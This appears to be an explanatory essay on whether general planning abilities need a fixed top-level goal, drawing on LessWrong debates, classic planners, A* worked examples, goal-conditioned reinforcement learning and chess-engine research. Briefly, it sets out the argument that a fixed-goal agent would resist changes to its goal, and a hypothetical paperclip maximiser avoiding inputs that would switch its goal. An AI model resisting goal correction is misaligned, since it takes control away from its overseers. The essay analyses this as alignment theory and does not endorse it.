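# Do general-purpose cognitive capabilities need a goal-directed wrapper?

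## What is the claim about goals and capabilities?

General-purpose cognitive capabilities are abilities such as planning, logical reasoning and inference from evidence, which a person or a machine can apply to many kinds of problem. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, disagree about what these abilities need in order to work. Some hold that a powerful mind must have one permanent goal that all its abilities serve. Others think of the abilities as tools that work toward whatever target they are given. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist framed the dispute this way in June 2022, when he asked on the forum LessWrong why so many people assumed that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities about as broad as a human's) would have a fixed goal.

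He had met the same bundle of assumptions in post after post. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. An AGI has a single top-level goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake and that its other goals serve. (Most of the literature calls this a "terminal goal".)
2. The goal is a permanent part of the AI's structure. The system's own workings will never revise it.
3. The system's outermost loop, the process that runs around all its other processes, optimises for that goal, or the system at least behaves as though it did.
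4. This loop determines which of the system's abilities to use at any moment, and how.
5. Control runs only downward. Nothing inside the loop can alter the goal.

Nostalgebraist called such a loop a wrapper, and this report uses "goal-directed wrapper" as the full name. Nostalgebraist's follow-up post, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), introduced the term "wrapper-mind" for a mind that has one. In a comment on that post, Donald Hobson reduced the idea to a constant utility function that does not depend on its inputs. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

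The people who make these assumptions attribute little of an AGI's skill to the wrapper. Suppose an AGI has the top-level goal of making as many paperclips as possible, the stock example in this literature, and also plays excellent chess. The paperclip goal contains no information about how to play chess. The AGI plays well because some internal routine optimises for winning the game, which is a subgoal, a limited target for one capability. Nostalgebraist extended the point to much broader abilities, such as devising proofs in arbitrary formal systems, working out what a person is thinking, and finding economical hypotheses to explain observations. Each of these is a capacity to optimise for something other than the top-level goal. Yet on the usual view, it is "not enough" for an AGI to be superb at all of them, and it must also have a separate wrapper that directs them.

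Nostalgebraist countered that general abilities can be "plugged in" to many different subgoals and work properly without a wrapper to direct them. He offered human beings as an example. Someone could accept this and still expect AGIs to have wrappers, because training might produce them even if capabilities don't require them. Nostalgebraist raised that possibility too, and asked whether natural selection or gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training) had ever been known to produce one.

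### Four claims in one

"A capability needs a goal" can mean at least four things, and readers can easily confuse an argument for one with an argument for another.

- *Target*: each use of a capability needs something to aim at.
- *Selector*: something must settle which subgoal the system pursues next.
- *Single goal*: the selector must rank all subgoals by how well they serve one goal.
- *Fixity*: that one goal must never change.

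Target is close to a truism, since a planner needs something to plan for and a theorem prover needs a theorem. Nostalgebraist's own description of the abilities as capacities to optimise for subgoals depends on it. But Target means only that each use of a capability has some goal, not that all uses serve the same goal, just as every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of every child.

Selector is nearly as hard to deny for any system that does more than one thing. The selector might be a person typing requests, a rule, a competition among several values, or a goal-directed wrapper. A queue that passes on jobs in order of arrival is also a selector, and it contains no goal, although somebody presumably had a purpose in setting it up. So Selector does not imply Single goal either. A defender of the wrapper can reply that a queue is a poor selector, and that a system without one overall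 goal has no principled way to trade off its subgoals. That may be right, but it is an argument about how to select well, and it needs further premises.

Single goal and Fixity are also independent of each other. A machine that maximises paperclips until its owner types in a different goal has one goal at a time, but that goal isn't fixed. A machine with two permanent drives that take turns has fixed goals, but they don't amount to a single goal if there is no common standard for weighing one against the other. A single goal can still be complex, since a permanent weighting of a thousand different concerns is one utility function. Vladimir Nesov made this point in reply to nostalgebraist, arguing that on the standard view the richness of human values shows only that the human goal is very detailed, and that a paperclip maximiser with a sufficiently detailed goal would be the same kind of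 thing.

Of the four, nostalgebraist objects most to Fixity. The question he calls most pressing is why the goal should be fixed, with no internal process able to update it. He accepts Target and does not dispute Selector; in the discussion of his post, he describes a human "outermost loop" that sometimes uses deliberate, decision-theoretic reasoning as one tool among others. He doubts Single goal, at least for people, because he does not think all human behaviour comes from some high-level preference function.

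Nostalgebraist is concerned with whether an AGI must have fixed preferences, and says that whether it must have consistent ones does not matter for his purposes. Consistency has a large literature of its own. Preferences are inconsistent if, for instance, they run in a circle. Someone who will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, an apple for a cherry and a cherry for a banana can keep going round the circle and losing money. Coherence arguments start from cases like this and conclude that a capable agent will act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. But an agent could have consistent preferences on Monday and a different, equally consistent set on Friday. Getting from consistency to Fixity requires a further assumption, for instance that the agent on Monday cares what it will be doing on Friday and can act to control it.

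One well-known argument does bear directly on Fixity. An agent that already optimises for a fixed goal will resist changes to that goal, because almost any replacement would lead to worse results, judged by the current goal. Nostalgebraist grants this but objects that the argument starts from an agent that already has a wrapper, so it cannot explain how the wrapper got there.

He takes no position on how modular the capabilities are and allows that they may all be special cases of one big capacity for general reasoning. His argument holds in either case, because a single reasoner can be given different subgoals at different times, just as a collection of specialised routines can.

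### From a chess move to a carton of milk

The most natural place to look for the missing argument is the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to establish the picture of AGI that nostalgebraist questions. His article *Consequentialist cognition*, on the alignment website Arbital, defines consequentialist reasoning as selecting policies by their predicted consequences. (This is unrelated to the moral theory called consequentialism.) Such a reasoner forecasts what each available action would lead to, ranks the outcomes, and takes the action whose forecast outcome ranks highest. A chess program that searches many moves ahead meets the definition, but only within the narrow domain of chess.

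Human beings can do this across domains, and Arbital treats that as one of the critical aspects of human intelligence. In its example, someone makes a chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, and uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to a supermarket for milk. A program that knows only the rules of chess cannot plan beyond winning the game. Planning all of these steps requires knowing about prizes, car rental and shops, and being able to carry a purpose from each domain into the next.

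Every link before the milk is an instrumental goal, a subgoal pursued because it helps to reach some further goal. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky tests for these by checking whether a goal loses its value when it no longer leads to the further goal. In his example, someone wants chocolate from the supermarket, so he must drive, so he must get into the car, so he pockets the keys. If the radio then reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, he no longer has a reason to drive or to take the keys.

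The chain explains why the chess move is a good one for someone who wants milk. It doesn't explain why they should get milk, or what they should do once they have it. A chain of reasoning needs a last link, but that link may itself be a subgoal that came from somewhere else, such as a child's request, a habit or a recipe. The wrapper claim is much stronger, because it requires every chain the system ever follows to end in the same goal, and the system to always choose among chains on that basis. A wrapper controls all of a system's reasoning, which is different from the ability to reason across domains. Nostalgebraist describes himself as a cross-domain consequentialist who plans in many parts of his life but runs no outermost loop with a fixed goal.

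DragonGod (2023), in *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, distinguishes "partial" from "total" optimisation. Partial optimisation applies search or planning to particular tasks, such as winning a chess game, planning a trip or solving a puzzle, without specifying where the tasks come from. In total optimisation, a system chooses every action based on the expected consequences for its top-level goals. A system whose goal is to save as many lives as possible would eat, sleep, play or work only because doing so was the most tractable way to save lives at that moment.

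DragonGod goes on to argue that total optimisation in the real world is impossible because it requires too much computation. Nobody can calculate how writing one forum post will affect the number of lives saved in the future, for example, and chaotic processes limit forecasts however much computing power one has. This is a persuasive argument against explicit calculation at every step, but a weaker one against the wrapper. A system with a fixed goal could use simple rules of thumb for nearly all of its daily choices and consult the goal only when something new came up or the rules seemed to need revision. That would still be a wrapper in nostalgebraist's sense, provided the goal remained the final authority and nothing could change it.

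Arbital also raises the worry that consequentialism may arise by default in anything that is optimised hard enough. Natural selection has no foresight, but it selected for reproduction so strongly that it eventually produced organisms that reason explicitly about the future. This is some reason to expect the same ability in advanced AI, but not yet a reason to expect a fixed goal to control that ability. Nostalgebraist cites these same organisms as lacking a wrapper.

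### Can any behaviour count as pursuit of a fixed goal?

A quick defense of the wrapper is that everything has one. If someone's goals seem to change, a defender can write the changes into the goal. Charlie Steiner said in passing, in his comment on nostalgebraist, that whatever dynamics one programs in, the result will still be equivalent to some fixed goal.

He is right, and the reason is completely general. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has made the construction familiar. Let h be everything that has happened to a system so far, and let π(h) be the action the system takes after h. Define a utility function as follows:

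U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so it maximises U perfectly. The construction works whatever the system does, so it applies both to a grandmaster and to the creature that only twitches in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* puts Shah's reasoning in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. Neither piece disputes this step, though both defend a connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour on other grounds.

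U can't be written down until one knows the system's whole policy, so it predicts nothing. If "has a fixed top-level goal" can mean "maximises something like U", then the wrapper claim is true of every possible mind and even of rocks, and nobody should find it alarming. Nostalgebraist's own list is open to this problem because it counts a system that merely behaves "as though" it had the outermost loop, which every system does unless the goal is restricted in some way.

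One remedy is to make the claim about internal structure. DragonGod reserves the term "mechanistic" optimisation for a procedure that evaluates an objective on the options it searches through. Applied to the wrapper, this means that the system contains a representation of the goal, that the process which calls on the capabilities uses this representation, and that no lower-level process can change it. An engineer with good enough tools could check this by altering the stored goal, which should redirect everything the system does, and by altering a capability, which should leave the goal unchanged.

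The other remedy still relies on behaviour but restricts which goals count. DragonGod requires a goal to be compactly specifiable, which rules out U, and nontrivial, which rules out a goal that gives every state of the world the same score, since even a rock maximises that. It also seems right to require that the goal be named in advance and that it predict what the system will do in situations that nobody used to work the goal out, because behaviour in familiar situations can mislead. Arbital mentions a program trained to play the video game Pong, which may only repeat moves that won before, with no model of what happens when the paddle moves. While the game stays the same, its play can look just like that of a program that forecasts, but the two may play differently if the game changes.

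The restriction matters for Hobson's example of a paperclip maximiser that will switch to making staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. By his definition it has no wrapper, because an input can change its utility function, but by Steiner's method it has a fixed goal of making paperclips before it sees the walrus and staples afterwards. Both descriptions fit everything the machine makes, but they can differ over what it should do before the switch. If its goal is simply to make paperclips and it can foresee the switch, it should make some effort to avoid walruses in hats, since seeing one would reduce paperclip production. If the switch is part of its goal, it has no such reason.

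A commenter called Darcey, also replying to nostalgebraist, described a harder case, a paperclip maximiser that has no built-in definition of a paperclip and must learn from people what one is. It learns that people use paperclips to hold sheets of paper together, so it makes sure that people and paper continue to exist, and it makes bigger clips when people start to clip thicker bundles. Darcey wondered whether this is a wrapper-mind. On the structural reading it is, so long as its instruction is to make whatever people mean by "paperclip" and nothing in the system can change that instruction. Its beliefs about what satisfies the instruction keep changing, and its behaviour changes with them. If people began to use the word for teapots, it would make teapots. An observer who saw only the output could easily conclude that the machine had no fixed goal.

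## How can one planner serve many goals?

A planner can serve many goals if it treats the goal as an input. Planning is then a function with three arguments: a model of how the world works, a starting state and a goal. It returns a plan. The goal has the same status as the starting state, in that someone or something supplies it for each run and the planner needs no goal of its own between runs. In symbols:

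Plan(M, s, G) = the plan p that maximises E[G(outcome)], given M, s and p.

M is the world model, the system's internal representation of how its environment behaves and responds to actions. G gives every outcome a score. E is the expected value, here the average score of the outcomes M predicts for the plan, weighted by their probabilities. M doesn't have to be complete. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

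Suppose a robot has to take a parcel upstairs. Its model predicts that the lift takes two minutes but breaks down one time in five, and that the stairs take eight minutes and work 99 times in 100. If G gives one point for delivery at any time, the stairs score 0.99 and the lift 0.8, so the planner chooses the stairs. If G gives the point only for delivery within five minutes, the stairs score 0 and the lift still scores 0.8, so the planner chooses the lift. The planner uses the same predictions and the same procedure for comparing them in both cases.

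A planner like this is retargetable, meaning it can serve a different goal when only the goal specification changes. It fits the claim called Target because it can't return anything without a G, but the function doesn't determine what kind of selector supplies G.

### Early planners

Programs of this kind are nearly as old as AI research. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS). In a memorandum for RAND, the American research institute, Newell described GPS as a tool for exploring both general problem-solving mechanisms and how humans solve problems.

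GPS relied on means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, found a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If GPS could not yet apply the operation, it set a new goal of making the operation applicable and ran the same procedure on that goal. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a summary on an instructional design website, reproduces part of a run in which GPS had to turn one logical formula into another using a fixed set of rewriting rules. Near the end, the program has reached "(P or Q) and R" and needs "(Q or P) and R". It sets the goal of transforming one into the other, then of reducing the difference between their left-hand parts, then of applying the rule that swaps P and Q. After the swap, the formulas match. GPS used the same few methods for the user's goal and the goals it created along the way.

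STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, separated goals from world knowledge more explicitly. A STRIPS problem lists the facts that hold at the start, the facts that should hold at the end, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before a robot can perform it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. To give the robot a new job, an engineer changes the facts that should hold at the end and keeps the same actions.

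### One grid, two goals

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard method for finding routes, and it is simple enough to run by hand. Here is a small map for it:

```
row 3    .   .   .   .   .
row 2    .   .   #   .   .
row 1    S   .   #   .   .
col      1   2   3   4   5
```

A move goes one cell up, down, left or right. The start S is (1, 1), with the column first. A wall fills the two # cells, so the only way across is through the gap at (3, 3). A* scores each cell n that it might visit next with

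f(n) = c(n) + h(n, g).

Here c(n) is the number of moves from the start to n, and h(n, g) is the grid distance from n to the goal g, which is the number of columns plus rows between them, ignoring the wall. So f(n) estimates the total length of a route through n. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest f, breaking ties in favour of the lowest h, and scores that cell's neighbours. It stops when the cell it takes is the goal.

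Let the goal be (5, 1), at the far end of the bottom row. These are the scores for the two possible first moves, along with the scores for a different goal, (1, 3), in the top left corner:

| Cell | c | h to (5, 1) | f for (5, 1) | h to (1, 3) | f for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), right | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| (1, 2), up | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

When the goal is (5, 1), A* first goes right until it hits the wall. The cells with the next lowest score are (2, 2) and (1, 2), both with f = 6, and it explores both. The lowest remaining score is then 8, at (2, 3). From there, a line of cells that all score 8 leads through the gap and down to the goal. The route has eight moves, and A* explores nine cells before reaching the goal.

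If we change g to (1, 3) and run A* again, it goes up first, because (1, 2) scores 2 and (2, 1) scores 4, and it reaches g on the next move. The map, the formula and the rule for choosing cells stay the same.

The same routine can work on parts of a problem. Every route to (5, 1) passes through the gap, so a planner that detects this can call A* once to get from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and again to get from (3, 3) to (5, 1). Each leg takes four moves, so the total is still eight. The two searches explore a total of eight cells instead of nine, because the grid distance now equals the true distance for both legs. The saving here is trivial, but splitting a problem can save a great deal of work on a large map.

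In this example, (3, 3) is an instrumental goal and (5, 1) is the goal it serves. Nothing in the A* routine marks this difference. It receives a pair of coordinates either way and processes them the same way. Only the process that made the calls records which goal serves the other. *Searching for Search*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, argues that retargetable search is useful even to a system with a single target if the system breaks its problem into subproblems, since each subproblem has its own target.

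### General-purpose search

Route-finding is a narrow skill. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) described a much broader version of the same ability. His example was a man called Benito, whose job had included finding housing for 13 people with two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas, moderating online debates and building a prototype of an office. Benito did most of these things only once, so he couldn't have relied on practice, but he still did a decent job.

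The post defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal specification from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan. We can check that the process works by evaluating the plan's consequences against the goal, but the process itself need not evaluate each possible action.

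Johnswentworth thinks people mostly plan by reasoning about constraints, whereas many of his readers had pictured search as "babble and prune", generating complete candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones. For example, someone with a full calendar who needs groceries will look for a free slot first. There are plenty of shops, so they can choose one after settling the time. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours the end of the day. Each of these steps eliminates a huge number of possible plans without examining them individually.

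Planning at this speed depends on heuristics, rules that guide a search cheaply without guaranteeing the best answer. But heuristics are specialised, and grid distance is no help to someone moderating a debate. If efficient search needs specialised rules, it isn't obvious how search can be general. Part of johnswentworth's answer is that there are general methods for producing heuristics. The best understood is problem relaxation:

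1. Start with a problem that has many constraints.
2. Ignore most of them.
3. Solve the easier problem that remains.
4. Use its solution to guide the search on the full problem.

Grid distance comes from this procedure. With the wall removed from the map, the shortest route from n to g has length h(n, g). The grocery planner who looks for a free slot first is also solving a relaxed problem, in which time is the only constraint.

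Johnswentworth also argues that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. If someone's time is scarce, "find a free slot first" works for meetings, holidays, exercise and trips to the cinema, but it would be a poor rule for someone with empty days, whatever they were planning. In the grid, the formula for h works for any open cell as the goal and wherever the walls are, since a wall can only make a route longer. But it depends on the fact that a single move in that environment never covers more than one cell. Johnswentworth thinks heuristics carry over between goals because an environment places the same constraints on everything people do in it. Physics, the law, money and time limit nearly every project, and the same few constraints are usually the tight ones.

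If this is right, a planner's ability comes mostly from knowledge that it can use for all its goals. A planner that has learned how an environment works can then pursue a new goal there with little extra learning. This is the strongest reason to think that planning ability doesn't depend on any one goal.

One commenter, Oliver Sourbut, thought the definition too broad because it seems to include solving a least-squares problem (such as fitting a line to data) by inverting a matrix. That method works on many different problems, but it computes the answer directly, without comparing proposed solutions. Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for processes that make such comparisons. The distinction matters for anyone looking for search inside a neural network, but less for the question about goals, because a matrix routine can also be applied to whatever problem it is given and has no top-level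 goal.

Leon Lang argued that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction, since a planner already needs a sense of which constraints are useful to drop. He also suspected that babbling returns at lower levels, such as when a computer searches a database of shops for open ones. Johnswentworth replied that babbling is fine once the subproblem is small, and that most of the work is breaking a big problem into small ones. This reply addresses the shop example but not the choice of constraints, so it remains unclear how much of a planner's skill lies in that choice.

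The account also covers only one part of problem-solving. Johnswentworth lists gathering information, building models and carrying out plans as separate abilities, and a general problem-solver would need general versions of these too. Gathering information is hard to make general because what is worth finding out depends on one's later goals. A planner that can accept any goal may still have a world model that lacks the facts a particular goal requires.

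### Learning with the goal as an input

Engineers wrote GPS and A* by hand. Most recent systems learn their behaviour, and a learned system can take a goal as an input too. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A standard component is the value function V(s), which estimates the long-run reward the system will collect from state s. An ordinary value function serves a single task. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) added the goal as a second input, giving V(s, g; θ), where θ stands for the parameters that training sets. The version most directly useful for choosing actions is Q(s, a, g), which estimates the long-run reward for taking action a in state s when the goal is g.

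Suppose the system loses one point for each move on the grid until it reaches its goal. The optimal Q for an action is then minus the number of moves in the shortest route that starts with that action. At the start with goal (1, 3), Q is −2 for going up and −4 for going right. With goal (5, 1), it is −8 for both, because the shortest route takes eight moves either way. A system that has learned these values doesn't need to search. It takes the action with the highest value for the current goal g, so its choice can change when g does.

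This grid has 13 open cells, so a complete table with four actions would have 13 × 4 × 13 = 676 entries. For anything much larger, the system has to estimate values for combinations it never tried. Schaul and colleagues trained their system by splitting the observed values into an embedding vector for each state and another for each goal. The system then learned to produce these vectors from descriptions of the states and goals, which let it estimate values for goals that were not in its training.

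Such estimates are reliable only if the new goal has something in common with the old ones. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* identifies two possible sources of this common structure: similarity between the solutions to different tasks, and the shared dynamics of the environment, such as its physics. The second is close to what johnswentworth wrote about heuristics.

Storing values instead of searching makes it harder to adapt when the world changes. If someone knocks a hole in the wall at (3, 1), A* with an updated map will immediately find the straight four-move route. The learned Q will still contain −8 for both first moves until the system gets more training. Both systems adapt immediately to a new goal, but the planner adapts just as easily to a change in the world, provided its heuristic still holds, because it stores its knowledge of the world separately.

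### What an agent for many goals must know

The learned system has no explicit model M, which raises the question of whether a system could be good at a wide range of goals without knowing how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions it could not. These are the conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what each action leads to never change.
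- The agent sees the state in full, and it always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Composite goals join simple ones into sequences of up to n steps, where n is the depth, or offer a choice between sequences.
- On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

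Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Someone who can only watch which actions the agent picks for different goals can then compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the unknown quantity is the probability that a push opens a sticky door, and its true value is 0.7. Each bet is a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways. It can start with move a and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or start with move b and then have it open more than k times in ten pushes. Its first move shows which outcome it is betting on. With k = 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so an ideal agent starts with b. With k = 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so it starts with a. The switch at 7 out of 10 suggests a probability of about 0.7.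 An agent with a failure rate above zero may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because the first move takes one step and each attempt takes two.

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) at depth 1,001 must encode P to within 0.071. At depth 1 there is no bound, and Richens and colleagues showed that none is possible, because an agent can be optimal at goals that end with the very next state while revealing nothing about the probabilities. Even at greater depths, the agent may know very little about rare events.

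They also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from random wandering. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the last condition. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered goals of greater depth n.

The theorem partly supports the view that capabilities are reusable. Its agents receive their goals from outside, and none of its conditions gives them a goal of their own. Competence at many goals requires accurate knowledge of one environment. But an agent with a goal-directed wrapper could satisfy the same conditions, so the theorem is not evidence that capable agents lack wrappers. It also does not prove that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues point out that their result shows that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions)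 encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model. A large enough table of Q values would also satisfy the theorem's conditions.

The conditions are demanding, and two later papers modify them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state, provided δ is below 1/2. Oddly, as Cifuentes acknowledges, the extension to limited vision holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals in the proof refer to the real states and there is no deadline. After its first move, the agent can wander at random and do as well as any other agent, without ever detecting that it has succeeded. It only needs to know which bet is better. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, a completely blind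 agent could be optimal and know nothing about the world.

Another worry is that no real agent is good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if a suboptimal agent chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1, it exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This is not very surprising, since such an agent has no memory of which subgoals it has completed. They also proved that if an agent does well on goals that test a particular transition, its behaviour must encode that transition accurately, whatever it gets wrong elsewhere. For small δ, the error is at most about 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P). Lu and colleagues mention web tasks, which often depend on a single step such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. An agent with an accurate model of those steps can complete many tasks even if it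 is completely wrong about parts of the site it never needs. On this account, an agent can serve many goals to the extent that those goals depend on the parts of the world it has learned.

### Where the generality runs out

No planner can serve every goal efficiently. With four possible moves at each step, there are more than a trillion sequences of 20 moves, and each further move multiplies that number by four. Heuristics often avoid most of this work, but they can't always. Johnswentworth accepts that solving every problem with a short description would be NP-hard, which means no known method could do it in reasonable time in the worst case. He asks only that general-purpose search handle a broad range of problems in some realistic environment.

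A permanent goal, like the one a wrapper provides, can simplify planning if the goal is narrow. A system on the small grid that only ever goes to (5, 1) needs 13 × 4 = 52 values instead of 676, because it never has to do anything else. But a paperclip maximiser would need to obtain metal, negotiate contracts and repair machinery, so its planner would have to accept a wide range of subgoals even though its final goal is permanent.

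A planner also can't pursue a goal that it has no way to represent. The A* routine accepts a pair of coordinates, so you would have to rewrite part of it to get a route that visits every cell once. The goals in the theorem of Richens and colleagues include eventually reaching a state but not staying out of a state for ever. If a robot's world model doesn't distinguish clean floors from dirty ones, no choice of G will make it plan to clean. The permitted form of a goal is at least known for hand-written planners. For search that a neural network has learned, *Searching for Search* leaves open what form the target would take and how it would steer the rest of the process, so it isn't yet clear how to give a trained network a different goal.

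The last limit is that a change to the map can make the planner's heuristic wrong. Suppose someone adds a portal to the grid that connects (1, 3) and (5, 1) in a single move. The best route from the start to (5, 1) now takes three moves, two up and one through the portal. A* still returns the old route of eight moves, even though its map is up to date and it handled the same goal correctly before. The heuristic h still uses grid distance, which puts (1, 3) six moves from the goal. That cell therefore scores 2 + 6 = 8, and the tie-breaking rule prefers the cells near the gap. Setting h to zero everywhere would fix this, but A* would then search in all directions, which is very slow on a large map.

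Human experts have a similar weakness. *Searching for Search* cites the finding that chess masters remember positions from real games better than novices do, because they group the pieces into familiar patterns, but lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

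## What does the chess example show?

Nostalgebraist argues that if a paperclip maximiser plays chess well because of a routine that optimises for winning, and not because of its top-level goal, then the same routine should play just as well in an AI with a different top-level goal or none.

This inference also assumes that the routine gets nothing from the top-level goal except the instruction to play. Chess engines are a good test of this assumption because engineers have built many of them and researchers have examined how several work inside.

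### Reversing the goal of a search

Suppose an engine has to choose between two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. A win for the engine scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

| Our move | Scores after the two replies | Worst case | Reversed scores | Worst case, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 1 or 0.5 | 0.5 |

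Minimax, the classical method for games like chess, assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for us. A then guarantees a draw and B leads to a loss, so minimax picks A. To make the same program play to lose, we replace every score v with 1 − v. Now B has the better worst case, so minimax picks B. The tree, the rules and the procedure haven't changed. The program can be retargeted in the same way as the A* route planner.

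Minimax models the opponent as working against the program, so reversing the program's goal also means modeling an opponent who is trying to lose. An ordinary opponent would answer B by beating the program, which scores 1 on the reversed scale. B is the right choice against either opponent, but in a larger tree the best move could depend on which one the program faces. The opponent's goal is part of the program's world model, and a programmer has to set it separately from the program's own goal.

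### What an engine would have to relearn

A program can't search a real chess game to the end, so it needs a way to judge unfinished positions. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to do this by playing against itself. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, describe its main parts. A neural network takes a position s and returns two things:

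(p, v) = f(s).

Here p gives each possible move a probability, a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The other output, v, estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Engineers call the parts that produce p and v the policy network and the value network. A tree search then follows promising lines of play, uses v to evaluate the positions it reaches, and passes these evaluations back to the earlier moves. After a set number of repetitions, AlphaZero plays the move it has explored most.

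If we wanted AlphaZero to lose, we could keep the rules, since a bishop would still move diagonally. We could also keep the tree search, which works with whatever scores it receives. The policy network would get in the way, because it steers the search towards winning moves.

The value network is a more complicated case. Reversing the sign of v would probably work quite well for losing to an opponent who plays to win, because such an opponent will usually beat us from a position that v rates as hopeless. But if both sides are trying to lose, the reversed v can be badly wrong. It would rate an extra queen as bad, yet an extra queen can help a player who wants to be checkmated, because it makes it easier to force the opponent's moves. In chess problems called selfmates, White has to force an unwilling Black to checkmate White, and the composer usually gives White the stronger army.

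In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested a reversed goal in the board game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Misère Hex has the same moves, but the player who makes the connection loses. Soemers and colleagues trained a network on each game for 20 hours, using self-play similar to AlphaZero's, then had the two networks play each other with the same amount of tree search.

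On an 11×11 board, the networks trained on ordinary Hex and Misère Hex each won none of their 300 games when playing the other variant. Changing the board size reduced performance far less. Against networks trained on the size being played, the ordinary 11×11 network won 30% of its games on a 9×9 board and all of its games on a 13×13 board. The 13×13 result somewhat overstates how well its training transferred, because networks for larger boards completed less training in the same 20 hours.

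These results seem to conflict with johnswentworth's view that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. The Hex networks coped with a different board but failed completely with a different goal. However, Soemers and colleagues had trained each network on only one goal, so training did not reward keeping knowledge of the board separate from knowledge of how to win. They also transferred the networks without reversing the value output, so the search was guided towards the opposite of its goal. Some of the networks' knowledge may still be reusable. According to *General Board Game Concepts* (2021), features a network learns for one version of Hex can be useful for the other, even though its policy and value functions transfer badly.

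Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaZero from scratch for nine variants of chess. One variant kept the same moves and changed only the result of stalemate, from a draw to a win for the player who forces it. Training from scratch doesn't prove that the networks for ordinary chess would have failed, and they might have been a good starting point for such a small change. But the usual way to give an AlphaZero-type engine a new goal is to train new networks, and the old and new engines then share only the search, most of the rules and the training method.

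So "the routine that optimises for winning" is partly a general tool and partly a large store of knowledge about one goal. Nostalgebraist's argument doesn't depend on the proportions, since neither part contains anything about paperclips. But someone who hopes to reuse the routine for other goals needs to know how much of its skill will carry over.

### How trained networks choose their moves

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how well neural networks play chess without a tree search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates and had it play the move with the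 highest prediction.

Against human players on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, perhaps because programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more and don't resign lost positions. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and it can't have memorised the answers because nearly all the positions were absent from its training data.

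Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with a similar design. Their ratings show how much the search contributes:

| Engine | Policy network only | Value network only | Both, with 400 search steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

On this scale, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. Search therefore makes a big difference, but the networks are already strong without it, and they are the part trained to win. The top engines still use both networks and search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from the table's.

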